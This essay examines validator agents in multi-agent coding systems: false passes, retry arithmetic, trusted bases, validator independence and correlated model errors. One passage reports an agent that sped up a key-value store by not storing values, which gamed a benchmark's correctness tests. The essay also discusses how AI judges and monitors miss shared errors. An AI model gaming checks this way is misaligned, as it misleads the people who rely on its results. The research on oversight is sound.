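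Cursor also tried and dropped a quality-control role. An "integrator" checked and merged the changes from hundreds of workers, and the workers had to wait for this one agent. Requiring every change to be completely correct held up work too, because a single typing error could stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it. Cursor decided to tolerate a small, steady rate of errors, and Lin suggests a clean-up pass before release. That may suit a browser that Cursor never intended for outside use, but not a payment service, where refunds depend on safe retries.

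Cursor brought back checking in a different form in July 2026. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin compared Cursor's old and new systems on rebuilding the SQLite database from its 835-page manual. After four hours, the new system passed 73% to 85% of the hidden tests, depending on the models, and the old one passed 11% to 77%. The new system had several reviewers. Some saw a worker's entire conversation, while others saw only its output or the code. Lin suspects the reviewers contributed a great deal. But Cursor had also added its own version control, shared design documents and a neutral agent to handle conflicting changes, and it did not test the reviewers separately.

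Splitting the work between planners and workers saved money. The job cost $1,339 with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker, compared with $10,565 with GPT-5.5 in both roles. Cursor says the quality was similar. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports a cost of $5,153 for Opus 4.8 on its own, though Cursor graded that run only informally.

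### One agent with the same budget

A team of agents that uses several times as much compute as a single agent should do better, so a fair test has to account for compute, which much of the literature does not do. The review *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (2026) reports that teams of agents with tools outperform language models on their own, but this comparison doesn't show whether the team or the tools made the difference.

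Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, compared two setups in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, built entire programs with the same tools. In one, Codex worked alone, and in the other it could delegate parts of the job to subagents running in parallel. They scored the programs with hidden tests. The experiment tests delegation, not independent validation, because the main agent integrated and checked the subagents' work itself.

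| GPT-5.6 Sol on 30 random tasks | Single agent | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo: Python libraries from a written specification | 67.7%, at $3.02 per task | 70.6%, at $11.56 |
| ProgramBench: rebuilding an existing program | 76.2%, at $5.69 per task | 77.4%, at $18.32 |

Two later models scored 1.5 and 4.7 points higher on ProgramBench with divided roles. When Lyu and colleagues compared the setups at equal cost, the single agent did as well or better. These gains are also small compared with the variation between runs, since two runs of the same setup on one task differed by about 7 points on average.

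A further experiment suggests that part of the gain comes from more checking, which doesn't require a team. ProgramBench supplies the original program in a form that agents can run but not read, so they can compare its output with their own program's. Single agents often stopped as soon as one of their own checks passed. On skeema, a database tool, the agent's tests never connected to a database. Lyu and colleagues therefore added an instruction to try out the original program thoroughly before writing any code, and to check every recorded behaviour before finishing.

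On 16 hard tasks, this instruction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 6.7 points and its cost by 50%, while subagents raised the score by 8.8 points and the cost by 275%. The instruction's median gain was only 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 for subagents, so it helped a lot on a few tasks and little on most.

Starting a new conversation also helped agents working alone. Lyu and colleagues took programs that a single agent had worked on for 8 to 12 hours, then had one copy of the agent resume its old conversation and gave another copy an empty conversation every three hours. The copy with the empty conversation progressed faster over the first hour in all six comparisons, though the two usually finished close together.

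Equal budgets for a single agent and a team are hard to define. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. According to *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), that study matched the average number of reasoning tokens and the maximum number of rounds, but the single agent took 7.2 turns on average and the centrally coordinated team took 27.7. The later study sets a strict limit on all the tokens the agents write for each task, including their messages to each other.

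*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to expect little from teams on a fixed budget. Its experiments concern questions that require several linked facts, not code, and single agents matched or beat teams given the same number of thinking tokens. The explanation rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let X be the specification, Y one agent's message about it, and Z whatever a second agent produces from that message alone. Then:

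I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The second agent can't recover a requirement that the message left out. An executor in TeamBench that never sees the full requirements is in this position.

The theorem applies only if the second agent has no other source of information, so it does not cover a validator that reads the specification directly and runs the program. This may be why a validator helped in Anthropic's system, where it could use the application, but did harm in TeamBench, where it could only read.

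### How teams of agents fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) is the standard study of such failures. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the study sorts 1,642 records of agents at work, from seven frameworks, into 14 kinds of failure. These fall into three groups: faults in system design, misunderstandings between agents, and inadequate verification of the result. Cursor's conflicts over a shared file seem to belong to the first two groups, and TeamBench's false passes to the third.

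Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), argued that better models would not be enough, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if its structure is flawed. Cursor's experience partly supports this argument, since it had to change how its agents were organised to get them to take on hard tasks. A newer classification, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), recommends that agents check evidence and preserve disagreements. It also warns that superficial monitoring can make an unreliable system look trustworthy.

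### Hard tasks, easy tasks and newer models

Separation seems to help most on tasks that a single agent can't do reliably. Kim and colleagues sorted their 155 tasks by the single agent's score. The full team scored 15.7 points higher than the single agent on the lowest fifth and 8.8 points higher on the next, but between 6.8 and 10.1 points lower on the other three. Chance would produce some of this pattern even if teams made no difference, because the lowest fifth includes tasks on which the single agent was unlucky, and almost any second attempt would do better on those.

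Lyu and colleagues avoided this problem by using difficulty ratings based on the size of the original program. On ProgramBench, the median gain from subagents was larger on hard tasks for all three models, though the difference was negligible for GPT-5.6 Sol (2.0 points compared with 1.7). On NL2Repo, the gain was smaller on hard tasks. Lyu and colleagues suggest that subagents helped less there because NL2Repo provides no original program to check against. If so, extra checking helps little without a good oracle, even on hard tasks.

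A better model can make a validator unnecessary. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the sprints and moved the validator's checks to the end of the build. On work the new model did reliably alone, the validator only added cost. It still helped on work at the limit of the model's ability, such as a browser-based music studio. That build took about four hours and cost $124. The validator found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline, and in the next round it found that the record button didn't record anything.

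Lyu and colleagues report a similar trend for subagents. Over three generations of models, the average gain from using subagents on the 16 hard tasks fell from 8.8 to 6.0 to 2.8 points. The newest single agents worked longer before stopping, which left less for a team to add. But on the ten of those tasks that were in the random sample, the median gain rose from 2.0 to 8.4 points, so the decline depends on the choice of tasks and the type of average.

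For the payment service, these results support using a validator for retries, provided that it can use the service as a customer would. A single agent can easily leave a case untested, as Sion and April's did, and the specification defines what should happen. But the executor will almost certainly get a change to the wording of a receipt right alone, so a validator would add cost and might lead the executor to change something that already works.

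## Why does trust come to rest on the validator?

If a harness adds a result to the evidence record only after the validator passes it, an executor's mistake wastes some time and tokens but does lasting harm only if the validator passes the faulty result.

A false pass also harms later tasks, because later agents take the record as given. In the payment service, a false entry saying that retries are safe leads to wrong refunds, and a validator that relies on the same entry may pass the refund code too. The design by Ma and colleagues keeps an executor's unverified claims out of the record, but a validator's wrong judgements can still enter it. *Terminal Symmetry as a Carrier of Asymmetric Process Knowledge* (2026) simulates step-by-step construction with an unreliable validator. It uses the term "false certification" for the outcome in which every step counts as complete although at least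 one accepted step was invalid.

When the validator wrongly blocks correct code, the record remains true but incomplete. Usually this leads to one more attempt. It can also stop a correct release altogether, as with Sion and April's tests for unencodable passwords, because every further attempt fails the same faulty test.

### How much accepted work is correct?

The answer depends on three probabilities. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, s the chance that the validator passes correct work, and f the chance that it passes wrong work. Take p = 0.6, s = 0.95 and f = 0.2. Of 1,000 attempts, 600 are correct, and the validator passes 570 of them. It also passes 80 of the 400 wrong ones. The record gains 650 entries, of which 570, or 87.7%, are correct. As a formula:

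correct share = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

A share of 87.7% may sound acceptable, but a large program needs many subtasks. If 25 accepted subtasks each have this chance of being right, independently of one another, the chance that all of them are right is 0.877²⁵, or about 4%. Changing one probability at a time gives:

| Change | p | s | f | Correct share | All 25 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 87.7% | 4% |
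| The validator passes all correct work | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 88.2% | 4% |
| The executor makes half as many mistakes | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 95.0% | 28% |
| The validator passes a tenth as much wrong work | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 98.6% | 71% |
| The executor makes a tenth as many mistakes | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 99.1% | 80% |

The pattern is easier to see in odds. Before validation, the odds that an attempt is correct are p to 1 − p, here 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. A pass multiplies these odds by s/f:

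odds after a pass = p/(1 − p) × s/f

With s/f = 4.75, the odds become 7.125 to 1, which is again a probability of 87.7%. Cutting f to a tenth of its value multiplies the odds by ten. Raising s from 0.95 to 1 multiplies them by only 1.05, so a validator that never rejects good work saves attempts but makes the record only slightly more accurate.

By this arithmetic, the validator matters no more than the executor, since a tenfold improvement in the executor helps slightly more than a tenfold cut in false passes. But an executor's mistake becomes visible when the validator rejects it, whereas a false pass looks like any other pass.

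The overall pass rate doesn't reveal false passes either. In the example, 65% of attempts pass. If the executor were right 68.4% of the time and the validator never passed wrong work, 65% would also pass, but the record would contain no errors. To tell these two systems apart, a developer has to test the validator on work already known to be right or wrong.

The 4% figure assumes that errors are independent. With or without that assumption, about three of the 25 entries will be wrong on average. But if errors cluster, for example because the validator misreads one part of the specification, more projects will have none. In the extreme case, where all 25 entries are right or wrong together, the chance that all are right is 87.7%. False premises make error-free projects less likely, since an executor that relies on one is less likely to get its own task right. Later work can also expose an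 old error, as when a refund test finds two transactions for one purchase.

### Retrying until something passes

Since attempts are cheap, a developer might let the executor keep trying until something passes. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to be right, this doesn't change the correct share. Let a = ps + (1 − p)f be the chance that any one attempt passes. The chance that the first pass comes on attempt k and is correct is (1 − a)ᵏ⁻¹ps. Adding these chances up over N attempts gives:

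chance of a correct, accepted result = (ps/a) × (1 − (1 − a)ᴺ)

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula and a version for several models. As N grows, the last factor approaches 1, so the probability approaches ps/a, the correct share from before. In the example, the chance of a correct, accepted result is 57% with one attempt, 77% with two and 84% with three, but it can never exceed 87.7%. The chance of ending with a false pass rises proportionally, from 8% with one attempt toward a limit of 12.3%.

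Real tasks differ in difficulty, and the hard ones need the most attempts and yield the least reliable accepted work. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), the standard analysis, fits a simple model to the programs that Llama 3.1 8B wrote for HumanEval. Llama got 87% of attempts right on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones, and the validator passed all the correct work and a quarter of the wrong work. With these values, an easy task takes 1.1 attempts on average and 96% of the accepted programs are correct, while a hard task takes 2.9 attempts and only 37% of the accepted programs are correct.

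In a mixed set of tasks, the share of passing programs that are correct therefore falls with each attempt. Hard tasks make up 42% of the set at the start, 83% of the tasks that remain after one rejection, and 97% after two. Among programs that pass on the first attempt, 84% are correct, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third. On any given task, a program that passes on the third attempt is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first, but by then most of the easy tasks have already passed.

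### Tests on real programs

Stroebl and colleagues also measured the effect directly. They used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP as the validator, and the larger test sets HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to decide which programs were really correct. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers as well, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

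The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Some models couldn't have matched the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt even with unlimited retries, because their programs that passed the tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

In a further experiment, each correct program earned one point and each false pass lost a set number of points. With a four-point penalty, the best policy for all four models was to stop after at most five attempts, even though the attempts themselves lost no points. The share of passing programs that are correct falls with further attempts, and another attempt is worth making only while the odds that a pass is correct exceed the penalty. With a one-point penalty, the third attempt in the Llama example loses points on average. In the study's theoretical model, a ten-point penalty made it best for almost every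 language model not to try. Charging customers twice could easily be ten times as harmful as releasing a feature late.

These experiments used short problems, tests written by people, and models that are now old. Much of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. Stroebl and colleagues expected that tests written by models might make the problem worse, but did not try any.

Iyengar's paper is the most thorough later test, though it reuses published programs and verdicts instead of running new models. It covers mathematics, science questions and code. Given enough attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct found a correct answer to 98% of the problems in one mathematics benchmark, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43%. At that point, improving how the answer is chosen helps far more than generating more attempts.

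On HumanEval+, Iyengar found that f, the share of wrong programs that were accepted, rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The paper presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' finding, but they reported the share of accepted programs that were wrong, which is lower for strong models. Both results can hold because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs, and the faults that remain are presumably the subtle kind that tests miss.

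A validator therefore has no fixed f, so a developer who upgrades the executor has to measure f again, as Iyengar recommends. Suppose a new executor raises p from 0.6 to 0.8, but its mistakes are harder to spot, so f doubles to 0.4. The chance that 25 entries are all correct is then 8%, compared with 28% if f had stayed at 0.2.

Iyengar also measured the effect of false blocks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports. The validator was a language model that estimated each patch's chance of being correct. With one attempt per bug, rejecting every patch rated below 50% lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, so the validator had blocked nearly a quarter of the correct patches. Rejecting these patches helped only with four or more attempts, when a later patch could replace a blocked one. However, wrong patches and missing patches count equally in this score. A payment company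 would probably accept many false blocks to avoid a single double charge.

Related work outside coding mostly agrees. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that using a validator to guide a solution step by step works better than plain repeated attempts when attempts are few, but worse as their number grows. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) finds that false passes have a small benefit on a limited budget, because they end retries on hard problems sooner and so allow more of the other problems to be solved.

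*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) studies the limiting case in theory, for systems that retrain a model on its own accepted results. It shows that a constant f becomes dangerous once the easy discoveries run out. In the notation used here, wrong results outnumber correct ones among those accepted when (1 − p)f is greater than ps. With s = 0.95, an executor that is right one time in ten can tolerate an f of about 10%, but one that is right one time in a hundred can tolerate only about 1%. Coding agents don't normally retrain between tasks, but the same condition applies to any task they rarely get right.

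### Who checks the validator?

One remedy is to add a second validator and have the harness admit only work that both pass. If the validators' errors are independent, each one multiplies the odds that the work is correct by s/f. The correct share rises from 87.7% to 97.1%, and the chance that 25 entries are all correct rises from 4% to 48%. But the validators also block nearly 10% of correct work, up from 5% with one. If the second validator makes exactly the same errors as the first, adding it has no effect.

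In Iyengar's data, replacing a single call with the majority verdict of nine calls to language-model judges had mixed results. It reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and that of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The ratio of these two rates, s/f, fell slightly, so the extra calls did not improve accuracy on MATH-500.

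More reviewers help even less when the fault is in something they all rely on. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. It achieved six times the throughput by not storing the values. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the program regenerated them on request and passed every correctness test. Any number of validators could have run that benchmark and agreed that the program worked.

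Whoever judges the second validator can also be wrong, and so can whoever judges that judge. Putting a person at the end of the chain doesn't stop this regress. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes an economist's own use of one AI system to attack the proofs of another. The economist sorted the objections by hand because some were mistaken, and acknowledges never having measured the errors in that sorting. Benchmarks have the same problem. Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified in which 7.8% of the patches counted as correct failed the developers' own tests.

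One reply is that the chain can end early because checking is often easier than producing. An executor may need hundreds of steps to write a payment service that still works when replies are lost, while a script that tests it by sending one payment twice and counting the transactions takes a few lines. If the script counts two transactions, the service is wrong, and anyone can rerun the script to confirm it.

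Checking works best for showing that code is wrong. The requirement that a retry must never create a second transaction covers cases such as two requests that arrive at the same moment, or a server that crashes after storing the payment but before storing the key. Showing that no such case fails may be harder than writing the service. A validator that finds no fault has only failed to find one in the cases it tried. *Theorist Toolbox* makes the same point about proofs. Checking is also not much easier than writing the code when the validator must work out the right answer itself, as the testers of Hamdi and colleagues' finite element programs had to.

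The other reply is to make the checker so small that people can read it and test it thoroughly. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. It has only 65,536 possible input pairs, so a short program can try them all. When nobody can try every input, a developer can still test the checker on known cases. *VerifierBench* (2026) runs checkers written by agents on correct and incorrect solutions that the agents never saw. A small checker can even check the answers of a large program. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), a complex solver attaches a certificate to each answer, and a simpler program, itself proven correct, checks the certificate.

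A small checker can't test some requirements, such as that an error message should make sense to a customer. It can also work perfectly but check too little. For example, the program that tries all 65,536 additions doesn't test whether the circuit is fast enough or overheats. Even the smallest checker also needs other software to run.

### The tools that run the checks

That other software belongs to the trusted base, the parts of a system whose failure could let a wrong result pass unnoticed. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, made the classic argument for including it in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". Krentsel and colleagues summarise his lesson as being that you can't fully trust code you didn't create yourself, and that inspecting it isn't enough to establish trust.

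Thompson's example was a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Suppose someone alters a compiler so that it adds a fault whenever it compiles the payment service. A validator that reads the service's source code won't find the fault, because it is only in the compiled program. Reading the compiler's source code may not help either. Compilers usually compile their own next version, so the altered compiler can insert the same alteration into the next one even after someone has restored the source.

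A tool can produce a false pass without anyone intending harm. A test runner might look in the wrong folder, run no tests and report no failures. A test database might reject duplicate transactions that the live one accepts, making faulty payment code look safe. A validator could reason correctly in both cases and still pass faulty code.

For this reason, *Protocol-Driven Development* (2026) recommends treating validators with at least as much care as the systems that build and release the software, and suggests versioning and isolating validators where the stakes are high. Formal proofs have the same problem because, as Krentsel and colleagues note, a proof guarantees a program's behaviour only if the software that checks the proof is correct. The checkers in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* come with "trust manifests", which list what each result still depends on.

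A manifest for LongHorizon-Harness would include the validator's model and instructions, the tools it uses to inspect the work, the harness that enforces its permissions and delivers its report, the task selector that writes the contract and updates the record, and the folder that stores the record. The manifest would omit the executor only if the executor couldn't alter anything on the list.

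## How independent is a validator from the agent it checks?

If a validator overlooks the same errors as the executor, its approval adds almost nothing to the executor's own claim that the work is correct. A developer can separate the two agents in several ways, but then has to measure whether their errors differ.

### Four kinds of independence

The IEEE standard defines three kinds of independence. For agents, Sion and April split one of them, technical independence, into context (what the validator has seen) and model, which makes four.

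Context independence keeps the executor's mistakes from spreading to the validator. An executor that misunderstands the word "retry" will probably repeat the mistake in its comments and progress notes, and a validator that reads these before the specification may accept the wrong meaning. Ma and colleagues' validator is mostly independent in this sense, since it reads the executor's report but not the executor's conversation. Some of Cursor's reviewers were much less independent because they read the worker's whole conversation.

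Model independence matters because two copies of one model had the same training and may share a gap in their knowledge, such as what a database does when two payments arrive at once. A fresh conversation doesn't fill that gap. Ma and colleagues used one model in all three roles, while Hamdi and colleagues paired models from two companies.

Without independence of management, an executor could skip validation whenever it expects its work to be correct, or request only the checks it expects to pass. The executor has no control over validation in LongHorizon-Harness, but it has some in Anthropic's system, where it helps write the contract.

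Independence of incentive is the hardest kind to recognise in an agent, because an agent has no salary or budget. A validator's incentives come from its training and instructions. If a developer keeps adjusting a validator until more projects finish on time, the adjustments may just teach it to approve more work. The harness's code and logs show what each agent can see and start, but not what a model's training rewarded.

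An executor and a validator could be independent in all four ways and still make the same mistakes. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, an essay on chip design, Wang (2026) warns that different agents may share training data, a mistaken specification or feedback from the same faulty check. So Wang also recommends requirements written by someone else, several checking methods, and tests that the designing agent never sees.

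### How one misreading produces matching code and tests

The executor that takes "retry" to mean any payment of the same amount to the same shop within a minute writes both its code and its tests from that reading:

| Event | Transactions the specification requires | Transactions the code stores | Transactions the executor's test expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retry after 20 seconds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
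| A retry after two minutes | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Two separate coffees within a minute | 2 | 1 | 1 |

All three tests pass, although the code is wrong in two of the three cases. Adding tests wouldn't help, since they would come from the same reading of the specification. Sion and April call the specification S and the executor's interpretation of it Ŝ. Tests derived from Ŝ can only compare the code with Ŝ, so they pass whether or not Ŝ matches S.

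A validator that starts from the specification forms its own interpretation. If it reads "retry" correctly, its test for the two coffees expects two transactions, and the code fails. But the validator may also misread the specification as the executor did, especially if the specification is vague. Wang gives the example of an instruction to "preserve throughput" in a chip, which could mean one transfer in every clock cycle, a certain average rate under uneven traffic, or a limit on delay. A fresh context stops the validator from copying the executor's interpretation, but two agents can easily choose the same one separately.

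### Sion and April's experiment

Sion and April tested how much a fresh context and a different model help a validator. They wrote a service for documents and payments and deliberately planted 14 faults in it. They also had Mistral Medium 3.5 write a room-booking service with 17 faults and Qwen 3.7-Plus write an equipment-loan service with 15, so that the results would not depend only on faults they had written themselves. They dropped a service by Gemini 3 because repeated corrections failed to fix its problems.

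Each service had a specification with ten requirements, a correct reference version, a few visible tests and a larger set of hidden tests. Each seeded fault was one small edit that made the reference version fail the hidden tests while still passing the visible ones.

The executor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, read the specification and the visible tests, wrote a program and its own tests, and had up to five rounds to make everything pass. Validators in fresh conversations then all started from that program. There were five runs of each service, 15 in total, and each set of tests had 230 chances to detect a fault (46 faults, five times each).

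A validator worked in one or both of two phases. In the specification-first phase, it wrote tests from the specification and the name of the class to test, without seeing any code, and the harness then froze those tests. In the code-aware phase, it read the program and wrote more tests. If its tests failed to catch some slightly altered copies of the program, it then received up to six of those copies and could add tests for them.

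The harness ran all the tests on the program and described any failures to the executor, without showing it the test code. The executor had up to three rounds to repair the program, and it could reject a failure that contradicted the specification.

| Who wrote the tests | Seeded faults detected | False oracles among the tests | Correct programs blocked, out of 15 | Blocked after correcting the harness | Extra tokens per run |
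|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The executor | 85.1% | 0.6% | 0 | 0 | none |
| Claude, specification-first only | 90.6% | 1.9% | 13 | 6 | 67,000 |
| Claude, code-aware only | 93.7% | 1.0% | 11 | 6 | 76,000 |
| Claude, both phases | 95.4% | 0.7% | 14 | 8 | 126,000 |
| GPT-5.5, both phases | 85.1% | 2.3% | 4 | 0 | 70,000 |

The detection rates weight the three services equally. Across all three services, the executor's tests detected 196 of the 230, Claude's two-phase tests 220, and GPT-5.5's 197.

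Before the main runs, Sion and April registered two hypotheses. The first was that a two-phase validator on the executor's model would detect more faults than the executor's tests. It did better on 11 faults and worse on one, and tied on 34. Leaving out the ties, if neither set of tests were better, each of the 12 remaining faults would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1, in either direction, is:

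2 × (12 + 1) / 2¹² = 0.006

The second hypothesis was that the two validators' models would perform differently. Claude did better than GPT-5.5 on 13 faults and worse on none. If the models were equally good, the probability of either model doing better on all 13 would be 2/2¹³, or 0.0005 after correcting for testing two hypotheses.

These calculations assume that each fault is detected independently, although one good test can catch several similar faults. The advantage over the executor's tests also came from only two services. On the loans service, the executor's tests and all three Claude validators detected the same 14 faults in every run and missed the fifteenth.

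Where the validator did better than the executor, it usually tested an interaction that the executor had programmed correctly but not tested, such as the link between payment keys and the customer's account. In all five runs, the executor's tests missed a fault in that link and a similar fault in the markers that keep a user's place in a long list. The two-phase Claude validator detected these faults in 6 of 10 chances, so having a fresh context did not make it thorough either.

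Sion and April credit the gain to the fresh context, but the validator also did extra work. The experiment can't separate the two effects because the executor never got another 126,000 tokens to extend its tests in its original conversation.

### Reading the specification first

When the validator used only one phase, it detected slightly more faults by reading the code than by working from the specification alone. The code-aware phase by itself detected nearly as many faults as both phases together, with about 60% of the tokens. Sion and April nevertheless conclude that the specification-first phase accounts for most of the detection. In the two-phase runs, only the specification-first tests detected a fault in 27 cases, only the code-aware tests did in 7, and both did in 186. But the code-aware phase came second and started with the first phase's tests, so there was less reason for it to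 repeat what those tests covered.

Reading the code was also unusually safe in this experiment because the executor's programs were all correct. A validator that reads a faulty program may adopt the misreading that caused the fault, and the experiment could not measure how often that happens.

The specification-first phase also revealed gaps in the specification. The validator raised at least one open question in 91.1% of the runs. Sion and April had left five points in the documents service open on purpose, including whether a payment key may be empty. The two-phase Claude validator raised this question in all five runs, while the executor, the code-aware validator and GPT-5.5 never did. If a faulty app sent an empty key with every payment, a service that accepted empty keys could treat each new purchase as a retry of the first.

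### Why GPT-5.5's result doesn't settle the question of model independence

As a validator, GPT-5.5 detected no more faults on average than the executor's own tests did. But it differed from Claude in capability as well as provider. It may be worse at writing tests for such services, and it used little more than half as many tokens. Lower skill could hide any benefit from its different training, and Sion and April acknowledge that one pair of models can't separate the two effects. A second experiment with GPT-5.5 as the executor would help, because a validator that is better at testing should detect more faults whichever model wrote the code.

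A validator that uses a different model should help most when the executor makes a mistake that its own model tends to overlook. The experiment also did not test this case, because the executor made no mistakes in its final programs. The faults came from the researchers, Mistral's model, and Qwen, so Claude never had to find one of its own errors.

Changing the model also didn't help with the fifteenth fault in the loans service. Claude always missed it, and GPT-5.5 did no better than Claude on any fault, so GPT-5.5 must always have missed it too.

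### Correct programs blocked by faulty tests

The harness blocked any program that failed a test. Every final program was correct, so every block in the experiment was a false block. With Claude's two-phase tests, the harness blocked the program in 14 of the 15 runs.

Many of these blocks came from a defect in the harness. Programmers often write one test and attach a list of inputs for it, but the harness called every test without inputs. Tests written this way crashed on any program, even the reference version, and the harness counted each crash as a failure. The defect affected 282 of the 323 validator tests that had seemed invalid. An executor exposed the problem in one of the booking runs, when it replied that the tests had failed because nobody had supplied their inputs and left its program unchanged.

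Sion and April then ran the affected tests properly. Across the four validator setups, the number of blocks fell from 42 to 20, so the defect explains slightly more than half of them. Nearly all the others came from false oracles. These made up only 0.7% to 2.3% of the validators' tests, but one is enough to block a program. If a validator writes 100 tests and each has a 0.7% chance of being a false oracle, the chance of at least one is:

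1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 50%

A harness that accepts only a perfect score will therefore often block good work, even if its validator is very accurate. The experiment does not measure how often the same rule would stop a faulty program, because the executor never produced one.

### Programs written separately can fail together

Engineers tested the value of independent work long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a thousand, two versions with independent failures should fail together on one input in a million.

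Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it was run on a million more.

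Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. The researchers suspected that some parts of a problem are simply harder, so people working separately make the same mistakes there. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the study. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described their work inaccurately.

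*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 23 models, five coding agents and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

Many of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Several agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but for a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. A validator that works out the expected answer for a test is in effect writing another version of the program. If it makes the same mistake,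 its test will pass the faulty code.

Ron and colleagues still recommend voting, because groups of three programs averaged 131 failures, while single programs averaged 387. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and any two better programs can outvote it. Of the 11,844 groups that never failed, 10,296 contained at least two programs that never failed on their own. Other groups failed on as many as 419 inputs because two members shared a mistake.

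A validator is more independent if it uses a different model from the agent it checks, but the two models still tend to fail on the same problems. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used programs from twelve models for 224 competition problems. Majority votes among three programs from different models achieved 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent, compared with 27% when all three came from the same model. Changing the prompt made hardly any difference, so telling a copy of the agent's model to act as a strict tester probably won't give it different blind spots from the agent.

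No combination of models in that study beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which was right 98% of the time among the programs that passed an initial screening. The study didn't include the largest models. The programming problems it used were also unusually clear, which should have made shared misreadings rarer than in ordinary software.

### Models that favour answers like their own

Validators judge other agents' work. If a validator would have given the same wrong answer as the executor, it will mark that answer as correct.

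*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may occur because one wrong option is especially tempting. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared error.

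Kim, Garg and colleagues also used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. This made models less accurate than the judge look better than they were, especially those from the same company as the judge. It made more accurate models look worse, because they lost points wherever they were right and the judge was wrong. A validator with no evidence beyond its own knowledge may similarly reject the work of a stronger executor.

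Earlier studies had found that models favour their own output, which is known as self-preference. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether judges also favour other models that make similar mistakes. They needed a measure that allows for chance, because two accurate models will agree often even if their errors are unrelated. In its simplest form, the measure is:

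similarity = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is the 9 points above chance divided by the 18 points between chance and full agreement, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full measure also includes which wrong answer each model chose and its confidence.

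In a study of nine judges and 39 models, the judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%). Using another company's model as the judge may therefore reduce the bias without removing it. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

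These correlations come from older models, and the judges relied on what they already knew. A validator of code can run the program. If it sends the same payment twice and the database stores two transactions, its similarity to the executor matters much less. The similarity still matters when the validator decides what to test, or whether two transactions were the right result.

### What correlation costs

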